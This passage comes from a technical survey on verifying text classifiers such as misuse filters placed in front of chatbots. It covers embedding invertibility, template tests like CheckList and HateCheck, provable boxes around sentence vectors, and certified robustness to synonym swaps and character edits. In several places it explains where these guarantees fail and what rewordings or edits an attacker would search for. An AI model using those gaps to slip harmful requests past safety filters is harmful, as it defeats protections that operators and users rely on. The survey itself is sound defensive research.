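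These results don't make it possible to decode an arbitrary point of a region. Injectivity means that each vector belongs to at most one text. Decoding every point would require surjectivity, which means that each vector belongs to at least one text. Suppose there are only three texts and their vectors are the single numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Each number identifies its text, but if a verifier returns a counterexample at 0.63, SIPIT will compare it with all three and find no match. The classifier may handle the nearest text, at 0.5, correctly.

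*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Language models are not invertible in the strict sense, which requires both properties, but they are invertible when restricted to vectors produced by actual inputs.

Even when a point does belong to a text, that text can be hard to recover. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position, but a counterexample for a classification head gives only the last one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. SIPIT also requires the error at each position to be less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce.

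Kezins and colleagues, who verify classification heads, say that nobody can turn their counterexamples back into prompts because the final vector is a compressed encoding of the whole text. The injectivity result undermines this explanation for two of their three classifiers, which are decoder-only models, because in theory a prompt's final vector identifies the prompt. A better explanation is that the counterexamples are corners of boxes. A corner combines extreme coordinates from many different prompts, and there is no reason to expect any text to produce that combination. Kezins and colleagues found real failures by scoring the harmful prompts from which they had built the boxes.

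The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. If a model stores its final vector as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, there are at most $2^{65536}$ possible vectors, or about $10^{19728}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more possible texts than vectors once texts can be about 4,200 tokens long, so some texts must share a vector. Such collisions seem to be rare in practice. Von Strauss found none among sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits.

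### Tests as small specifications

Software testers have another option, which is to stay with actual texts and give up on covering a continuous region. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language models with three kinds of test. They tried it on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. These are the results for Google's service, mostly as it stood in November 2019:

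| Test | What should happen | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple texts get the label the tester has assigned | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | A change that does not affect the label leaves the verdict the same | Replace one place name with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change moves the score the right way, or at least not the wrong way | Add "You are lame." and the text does not become more positive | 34.6% |

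The first example comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", where each slot has a list of possible fillings. CheckList generates every combination. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the three lists, the test corresponds to the specification

$$\text{for all } a \in A,\ b \in B,\ c \in C: \quad \mathrm{class}(\text{“I } a\ b \text{ the } c\text{”}) = \text{negative}$$

A statement about every text a template can produce has the same form as the specifications that solvers check, but it ranges over a finite set. A template with three slots and ten fillings per slot produces 1,000 texts, and running the classifier on all of them proves or refutes the statement. The proof needs no solver and has no embedding gap. It also covers the whole model, from tokenization to the final score. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to find faults, so they report failure rates, but a single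 failure makes the specification false.

The other two kinds of test translate in the same way. For a directional test with a collection of texts $D$ and a list of negative phrases $P$, the specification is

$$\text{for all } s \in D,\ p \in P: \quad \mathrm{score}(s + p) \le \mathrm{score}(s) + 0.1$$

where the score rises with positive sentiment and 0.1 is the tolerance that Ribeiro and colleagues allow. Unlike a monotonicity requirement, which covers every possible addition, a directional test names the additions in advance, so the tester can leave out those that ought to change the verdict.

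HateCheck applies the template method to a classifier much closer to a misuse filter. A template such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" produces seven sentences, one for each protected group the tests cover. Röttger and colleagues paired hateful cases with harmless ones that differ as little as possible, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", so a filter that flags everything fails the tests.

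The results for negation show why a test needs both hateful and harmless sentences, since a detector can score very well on one kind and fail on the other. Perspective, a commercial detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 96.4% of hateful sentences such as "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" but passed only 3.8% of harmless ones such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". SiftNinja, a rival product, scored 2.9% on the hateful sentences and 96.2% on the harmless ones because it flagged few sentences of either kind.

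These specifications are weak because they cover few texts. HateCheck has 3,728 texts after the removal of ambiguous cases, with an average length of about nine words. An attacker has no reason to stay within the templates. Longer templates cover more, but ten slots with 50 fillings each produce about $10^{17}$ texts, which is too many to run through a classifier.

### Robustness to linguistic rules

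La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that language researchers took over bounded robustness from image recognition without asking whether it suits text. They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule $R$, such as "negate the sentiment", turns a text $s$ into a set $S'$ of new texts, which may need a different label from the original. If the model's accuracy is $p$ on the task and $p'$ on the new texts, the model is semantically robust for $R$ and $s$ when

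$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ \ge\ p - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance (here unrelated to the classifier's threshold). The model has to give the right answer after the change, whereas bounded robustness requires it to give the same answer.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks to be robust within a ball around each text's embedding, then tested them on negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. On negation templates, simple fully connected networks had 40% accuracy with ordinary training and 42% with robust training at the larger of two radii. Robust training reduced their accuracy from 47% to 28% on templates with mixed opinions, but it stayed at about 70% on sentences with mixed opinions from an existing dataset. It raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on the negation templates from 38% to 47%. Robust training clearly did not teach the networks these aspects of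 language, but the evidence that it made them worse is mixed. The balls were also tiny, with a radius of at most 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 wide.

BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained on film reviews, scored 79% on the negation templates without any robust training. It was no more accurate than the small networks on ordinary reviews, where all scored about 90%.

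Semantic robustness is closer to what the operator of a misuse classifier wants, but it is harder to prove. The definition relies on an "oracle" that always gives the right label and rejects texts unrelated to the task. Such an oracle would supply the exact description of meaning that verifiers lack, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use hand-written templates in its place. Their definition also averages over $S'$, so a model can satisfy it while failing on some of the texts. An attacker needs only one failure, so a guarantee against attackers would have to hold for every text in $S'$.

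## Regions around sentences in embedding space

Templates can list only some of the ways to reword a request. Casadio and colleagues tried to cover more of them by enclosing the vectors of several rewordings in one region and using a solver to check every point in it. They measured how many regions the solver could verify and how many other sentences fell inside the regions. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) had introduced software for these steps that saves each network and region in the standard file formats verifiers read.

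### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues used the two datasets behind the safeNLP benchmark. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask whether the user is talking to a machine. That half includes 680 ambiguous sentences that the researchers counted as asking. The medical dataset has 1,417 medical questions from Reddit and 1,500 questions on other subjects. Neither dataset concerns misuse, but as in misuse detection, the classifier must catch one kind of sentence and let everything else pass.

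The pipeline has five steps:

1. Make variants of a sentence. Simple rules add typing errors or change words, for example by deleting one, reordering several or altering a verb's tense. The language models Polyjuice and Vicuna rewrite whole sentences.
2. Embed the variants. Sentence-BERT turns each one into 384 numbers, and a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces these to 30.
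3. Enclose the vectors in a hyper-rectangle, or box, by taking the lowest and highest value in each dimension.
4. Train a small network to classify the vectors.
5. Ask a verifier whether the network gives the right class to every point in the box.

If $v_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the vector of the $i$-th variant, the box is

$$S = \{x : \ \min_i v_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i v_{ij} \ \text{ for every } j\}$$

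As in safeNLP, the solver analyzes only the small network, which has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, and not the frozen Sentence-BERT encoder, which has 22 million parameters. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 93.57% of test sentences in the robot data and 94.49% in the medical data.

### Why boxes replace convex hulls

A box contains many points that lie far from every variant. Suppose three variants have the two-number vectors (0, 0), (1, 1.2) and (2, 2). Their box has an area of 4 and includes the corner (2, 0), which is far from all three. Their convex hull, the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two of its points, is a thin triangle with an area of 0.2.

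Casadio and colleagues rule out convex hulls because the number of operations needed to compute one grows roughly as $p^{m/2}$ for $p$ points in $m$ dimensions. For 100 points in 30 dimensions, that is about $10^{30}$ operations. A box needs only the minimum and maximum in each dimension, and every verifier accepts boxes.

Another drawback of hulls is that they would almost never contain a new rewording, which a two-dimensional picture doesn't show. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so in a 30-dimensional space the hull of a sentence and six variants has no volume. Boxes can contain new sentences because they include space outside the hull.

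Rotated boxes fit more tightly. In the example, turning the axes by 45 degrees aligns one with the points and reduces the box's area from 4 to 0.4. Casadio and colleagues find the rotation by singular value decomposition, which identifies the directions in which the data vary most. They rotate the whole dataset once, before drawing the boxes, so the rotation suits the dataset as a whole better than it suits individual sentences.

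They also drew larger boxes, around all the sentences of a class or around clusters of similar ones. These boxes can contain sentences of the wrong class, so a shrinking procedure takes each unwanted sentence in turn and moves one side of the box inward just past it, choosing the side that excludes the fewest wanted sentences. Variants of the unwanted sentence may still lie inside the box. If the network classifies those variants correctly, no solver can prove that it assigns the whole box to the wanted class.

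### Provable regions hold few sentences

Casadio and colleagues call the share of regions that a verifier proves verifiability. Generalisability is the share of a set $V$ of embedded variants that falls inside at least one region:

$$G = \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

They tested it on 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 variants of the medical ones. They compared the boxes built from variants with cubes of a fixed radius around each sentence, drawn without regard to meaning. The table gives results for the network with ordinary training, checked with ERAN, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds.

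| Regions | Robot: regions proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes from word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | not tested | not tested |
| Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | not tested | not tested | 50.09% | 28.74% |
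| One shrunken box for the class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

ERAN verified almost all the smallest cubes, but on the medical data these cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. The ANTONIO paper calls proofs about such cubes "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". A single box for the whole class contains far more variants, but the solver cannot verify it.

Boxes built from variants do better than cubes, but unevenly. On the robot data, boxes from word-level variants have about the same average volume as cubes of radius 0.05 but contain 47.67% of the test variants, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the volume of those cubes and contain almost the same share of variants, but they have the advantage that ERAN could prove half of them.

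Casadio and colleagues stress that the word-level boxes cover very little of the embedding space, together filling about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the volume of the box around all the training sentences. Such a small fraction is less striking in 30 dimensions, where volume shrinks very quickly as width decreases. A cube of radius 0.05 is about 14% as wide as the large box in a typical dimension, so it fills roughly $0.14^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, of the large box's volume.

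The 47.67% figure counts variants inside any word-level box, proved or not, and ERAN proved only 1.80% of those boxes, so it is not the share of unseen questions that a proof protects. The variants are also new versions of the training questions, so the figure does not measure how often a box would contain a question that a new user thinks up. The rules that built the boxes also generated part of the test set. A rule such as changing a verb's tense can produce very few versions of a short question, so some test variants may be the same sentences that defined the box.

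### Marabou and ERAN on the same boxes

Some of ERAN's failures are due to loose bounds, so Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with Marabou, which is complete. Each cell gives the percentage of regions proved for the network with ordinary training.

| Regions | Robot: ERAN | Robot: Marabou | Medical: ERAN | Medical: Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
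| Boxes from all character-level variants | 0.87 | 4.88 | 39.71 | 64.03 |
| Boxes from repeated characters only | 1.66 | 9.46 | 48.71 | 66.83 |
| Boxes from word-level variants | 1.80 | 11.69 | not tested | not tested |
| Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | not tested | not tested | 50.09 | 61.57 |

Marabou proved more regions of every kind than ERAN. On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes were ten times as likely to be provable as the cubes with ERAN, but only 1.6 times as likely with Marabou, so much of the difference seen with ERAN was due to ERAN itself.

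On the robot data, even Marabou verified at most 11.69% of the regions of any one kind. The two classes are harder to separate there because a question such as "Are you a liar" is worded much like "Are you a robot?" but means something different. The medical dataset mostly contrasts medical questions with questions on unrelated subjects. Misuse classification is more like the robot task, since many harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

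Another comparison used the Polyjuice boxes and a network trained to be robust on them. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes safe, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. According to the paper's text, Marabou proves more boxes than α,β-CROWN, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Both are complete verifiers, so if they work correctly, they give the same answer on every query they both finish. Marabou therefore probably ran out of time on some boxes that were safe.

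The same test included CORA, an incomplete verifier that accepts zonotopes as input regions. It verified 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the boxes. A zonotope can fit the variants more closely, which makes it easier to verify but leaves less room for new sentences. Casadio and colleagues do not report how many variants the zonotopes contained.

Casadio and colleagues contributed the safeNLP benchmark to VNN-COMP in 2024. It was also part of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and Ladner and colleagues. Two tools settled every safeNLP query in 2026, so only a different network or different regions could raise the share of queries proved.

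### An earlier use of Marabou on text

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) used Marabou, a complete SMT-based verifier, to explain why networks classified film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Casadio and colleagues' later claim to be the first to use such a verifier on language is therefore too broad.

An explanation in this sense is a set $E$ of words that is enough to fix the verdict. As long as those words stay, the others can vary within limits without changing it:

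$$\text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t): \quad M(x') = M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the embedded text $t$, and $M$ is the classifier. The region $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$ keeps the vectors of the words in $E$ fixed and lets every other word's vector move anywhere in a box around the vectors of its $k$ nearest words. La Malfa and colleagues searched for the smallest set $E$ for which the statement holds, and used a verifier to check each candidate. They used Marabou for fully connected networks and Neurify for convolutional ones.

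If $E$ is empty, the statement is ordinary local robustness, so these queries count as verification of a text classifier. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version of the solver, also lists language among the fields where researchers have used Marabou to produce provable explanations. Casadio and colleagues can still claim novelty for applying such a solver to boxes of sentence vectors and for comparing it with an incomplete verifier on the same boxes.

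La Malfa and colleagues also compared their explanations with those from Anchors, a method that chooses words by sampling replacements for the rest of the text. For fully connected networks on film reviews, the Anchors explanations preserved the verdict for 99.6% of sampled replacements on average, but only 12.5% of them held throughout the boxes. Sampling can therefore miss many failures, though these may occur at points that are not the vectors of real words.

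### Training inside the boxes

Most of the boxes that a verifier cannot prove contain points that the network gets wrong, so Casadio and colleagues trained networks on such points. They used projected gradient descent, which searches a region $S$ for the point with the largest error. Each step moves a little in the direction that increases the error $L$, then returns the point to the region if it has left:

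$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(x^{(t)} + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^{(t)}))\big)$$

The usual version of adversarial training searches a cube and uses the same step size $\gamma$ in every dimension. Casadio and colleagues searched the boxes instead and set $\gamma$ separately for each dimension, because a box can be much wider in some dimensions than in others. They then trained the network on the worst points found. The table gives the percentage of boxes that Marabou verified.

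| Training | Robot: character boxes | Robot: word boxes | Medical: character boxes | Medical: Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.88 | 11.69 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
| Character-level variants added to the data | 8.49 | 13.90 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
| Worst points in cubes of radius 0.05 | 21.99 | 41.93 | 79.32 | 66.22 |
| Worst points in character boxes | 30.41 | 41.93 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| Worst points in word boxes (robot) or Polyjuice boxes (medical) | 25.82 | 45.12 | 81.94 | 82.24 |

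Adding variants to the training data improved results slightly on the robot data and worsened them on the medical data. A network can classify every variant correctly and still misclassify points between them, which a proof must also cover.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of this training to the boxes' link with meaning, but the results only partly support that. Training on plain cubes produced about 90% of the total improvement for the word boxes on the robot data, but less than a quarter for the Polyjuice boxes, where the shape of the box clearly mattered. Whatever the training, ERAN never proved more than 6% for the large boxes around clusters or a whole class.

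The networks in the table lost little accuracy. The one trained on word boxes scored 92.37% on the robot test set, compared with 93.57% for ordinary training. The downside was greater when Casadio and colleagues built the boxes from a mixture of typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rewrites. Recall (the share of robot questions that the network caught) rose from 91.29% to 98.63%, but precision (the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions) fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. If the test set is evenly split like the full dataset, the false-positive rate rose from about 4% to 17%.

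This matters for the proofs because every box in these experiments surrounds sentences that the network should flag, so a network that flags everything would again pass. Some of the increase in verifiability may therefore come from the network flagging text more readily, and the proofs alone cannot show how much. The trade-off was much better on the medical data, where recall rose from 93.25% to 97.36% and precision fell from 95.23% to 93.35%.

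### When the variants change the meaning

The specification assumes that every variant keeps the label of the original sentence. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 pairs of originals and variants. For robot questions that Vicuna had reworded, one annotator thought 78% kept their label and the other thought 70%. For variants made by the simple rules, the figures were 88% and 85%. The annotators often disagreed about which variants had kept their label, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

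Some of Vicuna's rewrites were odd. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" and rewrote a question about a missed period as a request to find a lost object. An invalid variant extends the box in its direction, and the specification then requires the classifier to give the wrong answer there.

The simple rules can cause the same problem. Casadio and colleagues did not negate medical questions, because "pain when straightening knee" would become "no pain when straightening knee". Negating a question about whether one is talking to a robot usually doesn't change what it asks. Negation can make a harmful instruction harmless, so a misuse classifier would need its own list of permitted changes.

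Casadio and colleagues filtered out bad variants automatically by keeping only those whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original sentence's vector. The filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. The share of robot boxes that Marabou verified then rose from 15.92% to 21.89%.

This filter is weak because it relies on the encoder whose mistakes it should catch. It keeps a sentence with a different meaning if Sentence-BERT places it close to the original. It also discards faithful rewordings that Sentence-BERT places far away, which shrinks the box. The proof then no longer covers those rewordings, so an attacker would look for them.

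### Measuring the embedding error

Even if every variant is valid, an unrelated sentence may land in the box. Casadio and colleagues measure this with the embedding error, which is the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. If $V^-$ is the set of vectors of such sentences, the embedding error is

$$F = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[V^- \cap S_i \ne \emptyset]$$

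where the term in the sum is 1 if region $S_i$ contains a vector from $V^-$ and 0 otherwise.

The final experiments used Marabou and boxes built from the mixture of typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rewrites. They also included two larger encoders, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

| Encoder and training | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: variants inside proved boxes | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: variants inside proved boxes |
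|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million, ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| 22 million, worst points | 15.92% | 19.00% | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| 22 million, worst points, filtered variants | 21.89% | 21.65% | 73.47% | 70.60% |
| 1.3 billion, worst points | 11.27% | 12.80% | 20.19% | 20.17% |
| 2.7 billion, worst points | 11.63% | 13.52% | 24.92% | 25.48% |

The larger encoders made verification harder. Casadio and colleagues connect this with the much greater volume of the boxes in those encoders' embedding spaces, although volumes are hard to compare across encoders because one may produce larger numbers than another.

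In every row, the share of variants inside the proved boxes is close to the share of boxes proved. This would happen if the test variants were the same ones used to define the boxes, since each proved box contains its own variants. The paper uses the same notation for both sets, and their totals match, with 44,013 variants of the robot questions generated before filtering and 44,013 used to test coverage. The 70.60% for medical questions is therefore weak evidence that the proofs cover unseen sentences.

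The highest embedding error was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 robot boxes. The 3,400 includes unproved boxes, but the error count appears to cover only proved ones. With roughly 700 proved boxes, the rate among them would be about 0.4%. One of the intruding sentences was "You a chump", a shortened form of "Are you a chump?".

On the medical data, none of 12,709 variants of non-medical questions fell inside a proved box, but most of those questions had little in common with the medical ones. A stricter test would use harmless sentences written to resemble the sentences in each box. For a misuse classifier, these would be questions like the one about culturing yoghurt.

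### Using the boxes as a filter

Casadio and colleagues propose placing such a network in front of a chatbot to route sensitive questions to a tightly controlled system with fixed rules. They suggest using the proved boxes alongside the network, so that either can flag a sensitive question.

A filter that flags every text whose vector falls inside a listed box satisfies the specification for all of those boxes by construction, without a solver. The filter adds nothing for proved boxes, because the network already flags every point in them, but it would be more useful for boxes that the solver could not prove. It would wrongly block any harmless sentence inside a box, but so would a network that a solver had proved correct on that box.

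The proof shows that the trained network flags every point in the boxes, but an operator could get the same result without the network by checking each vector against the boxes' lower and upper limits. Neither method guarantees that a harmful rewording will be flagged if its vector lies outside the boxes.

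## Bounds for word and character edits

Casadio and colleagues draw their boxes around the output of a sentence encoder, so a proof about a box does not cover the encoder. Researchers who specify the allowed edits word by word can instead define the region at the model's input. The proof then covers every step from the words of a text to the verdict, and the region contains, by construction, every text the allowed edits can produce.

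### A list of substitutes for each word

The most studied edit set lets an attacker replace each word of a text with any word on a fixed list. If $S(x, i)$ is the list for the $i$-th word of text $x$, including the word itself, the set is

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \ \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \ \text{ for every } i\}$$

With eight synonyms for each of 20 words, there are nine choices at every position and $9^{20}$ sentences, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$.

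In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this edit set on IMDB film reviews, where the median review has $10^{31}$ variants. They based their lists on an earlier attack on text classifiers. Each list holds up to eight of a word's nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, and a language model removes substitutions that would make the text much less likely.

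Giving all neighbours the same vector would stop any substitution from changing the score, but it would also give the same vector to words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues followed the chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If no listed substitution in any text changed a classifier's output, replacing "good" with "bad" would not change it either, for the same reason that only a constant classifier is globally robust. A synonym certificate therefore covers one given text and the substitutes listed for its words, but not the substitutes of those substitutes.

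### One box per word

Jia and colleagues cover all the variants of a sentence by drawing a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes. Twenty boxes are enough for a 20-word sentence, because the attacker chooses each substitute independently. Casadio and colleagues later drew boxes around the vectors of whole-sentence variants.

The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and each word adds $v_1 - v_2$ to the score. All three words add 1, but their box also contains (1, 2), which would add −1. In a text with 20 such words, the score is always 20, while the boxes give a lower bound of −20. As with balls around word vectors, the extra vectors can prevent a proof, but they do not make a completed proof invalid.

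A convex hull avoids this loss in the first layer. A weighted sum reaches its lowest value at a corner of the hull, and every corner is the vector of a real word. In the example, the hull is the line from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the bound is exactly 20.

Jia and colleagues kept the boxes but added a small trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before they draw the box. A layer that computed $v_1 - v_2$ would give all three words in the example the value 1, shrinking the box to a point. Without the trainable layer, they could not train a convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words, to a certified accuracy above 52.2%. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a model provably classifies correctly both before and after any allowed edit.

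### Training against the bound

From the boxes onwards the method is interval arithmetic, with rules that Jia and colleagues added for text models. The limits of a product are the smallest and largest of the four products of its factors' limits. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

$$u^{\text{weight}}_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{l_j}}$$

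These bounds are far too loose for an ordinary network, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to have tight ones. If $L$ is the usual training error on a text and $U$ is the upper limit that interval arithmetic gives for the error over all its variants, training minimises

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L + \kappa\,U$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. $U$ is itself a formula in the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other error. Training begins with boxes shrunk to the original words and gradually expands them. Starting with full-sized boxes cost the convolutional network 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

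The table gives percentages for 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for damaging substitutions. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and retains information from earlier words.

| Training | Network | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Random substitutions added to the data | Convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 |
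| Against the bound | Convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Against the bound | Average of word vectors | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Against the bound | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of reviews that are robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a better attack might find more failures. The true share is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the convolutional network trained against the bound, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on random substitutions. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds to compute, while the attack took over three hours.

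This training reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. The attack mostly succeeded on reviews where the network was already unsure. The network had given the right class more than 70% confidence before the edit in only 14% of successful attacks.

### A limited number of edits

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed at most $\delta$ changes in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). Each change was either a synonym substitution or a typing error that replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

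A separate box at each position would also cover texts with every character changed, so Huang and colleagues used a convex hull for the whole text. Let $x_0$ be the vectors of the original text and $d_m$ the change that one substitution makes to them. The corners of the hull are $x_0$ and the points $x_0 + \delta d_m$. A text with $\delta$ substitutions is an average of $\delta$ corners:

$$x_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_\delta = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{m=1}^{\delta}\,(x_0 + \delta d_m)$$

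The hull therefore contains it. When $\delta$ is greater than 1, the stretched corners usually don't correspond to any text. This is the tradeoff for keeping the hull small as the number of variants grows rapidly.

With few edits, Huang and colleagues could also run the network on every variant, up to 1,436,026 for one sentence, and so find the exact answer. These are the percentages for sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors:

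| Training | Unedited sentences | Under attack | Every variant tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typing errors added to the data | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| On the worst errors an attack finds | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Against the bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Training on attacks did slightly better than training against the bound when tested with the attack, but two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack had a failing variant that it missed. With synonyms, each sentence had at most 5,136 variants, and when every variant was tried the two methods were close, at 74.6% and 76.5%. Training against the bound helped most where the edit set was too large for an attack to search well.

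### Deleted words and toxic comments

In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions depend too little on their input. They required that deleting words never make a model more confident in its answer. A 20-word text has about a million subsets of words that could be deleted. In a model that adds up one vector per word, however, deleting a word replaces its vector with zero, so an interval from zero to that vector covers both keeping and deleting the word. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, training against interval bounds raised the share of verified examples from 2.8% to 18.4%.

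For a misuse classifier, this property would prevent a fragment of a flagged request from scoring higher than the whole request. It would not stop an attacker from lowering the score by deleting words. No useful classifier can prevent this for every deletion, because deleting all the words leaves an empty text, which should score low.

*Cert-RNN* (Du and colleagues, 2021) came closer to misuse detection by certifying recurrent networks, including a detector of toxic comments. It used linear bounds on the products inside such networks. Each certificate gives a radius around a word's vector within which the verdict cannot change. The radius protects against a particular substitute only if the substitute's vector lies inside it. La Malfa and colleagues found with film reviews that a large radius can also mean that a classifier ignores the word.

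### Counting character edits

Attackers can also insert and delete characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Boxes handle this distance badly because an insertion shifts every later character by one position, and a box that allows any character at every position contains every text of its length.

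Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead use Lipschitz continuity, with distance counted in edits. Let $g(P)$ be the margin by which the right class leads on text $P$, and $d$ the Levenshtein distance. Their method, LipsLev, computes a constant $G$ for which

$$|g(P) - g(Q)| \le G \cdot d(P, Q) \quad \text{for every text } Q$$

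The verdict then survives $g(P)/G$ edits, rounded down. With $G = 1$, for example, a margin of 2.6 survives two edits.

$G$ is a product with one factor per layer. For the layer that turns characters into vectors, the factor is the largest effect a single edit can have. This is the larger of the length of the longest character vector (for an insertion or deletion) and the greatest distance between two character vectors (for a replacement). A convolutional layer applies a separate weight matrix to each position in its window, and its factor is the sum of those matrices' sizes. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its factor, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

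The table shows results in percent for networks with a single convolutional layer. For each dataset, it uses one of the three vector norms the researchers tried.

| Dataset | Unedited texts | Every single edit tried | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
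| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts, so they are less impressive than they look. An adapted version of Huang and colleagues' interval method certified 61.5% of IMDB reviews against one edit, about twice as many as LipsLev. But it took 138 seconds per review, slightly longer than trying every edit, while LipsLev took about 0.005 seconds.

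The limit on $G$ greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate experiment on SST-2, networks without it classified 86% to 89% of unedited sentences correctly, compared with 63% to 67% for LipsLev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalising a large $G$ instead of fixing it. The strongest penalty raised verified accuracy to 55.7%, compared with LipsLev's 7% to 11% in that experiment, but only because the network assigned almost every sentence the same label.

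Short texts are harder to certify. The SST-2 sentences that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 127 characters, and those it did not certify averaged 98. This is a disadvantage for misuse detection because a harmful request can be a single short question.

LipsLev has one advantage over synonym certificates for a misuse filter, because $G$ applies to every pair of texts. If the operator measures the harm score before the sigmoid and lowers the threshold by $kG$, the filter flags every text within $k$ edits of any text that scores above the old threshold, even if nobody knew the original text in advance. The lower threshold would cause more false positives, some of them unavoidable, because a harmless text can be one edit away from a harmful one, as "Do not put metal in the microwave" is from "Do now put metal in the microwave".

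### Growth bounds and their percentages

A growth bound limits the effect of changing a word's vector. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $F_i$ with respect to input number $j$, wherever that slope is measured. If an edit changes the inputs by $\delta_j$, then

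$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

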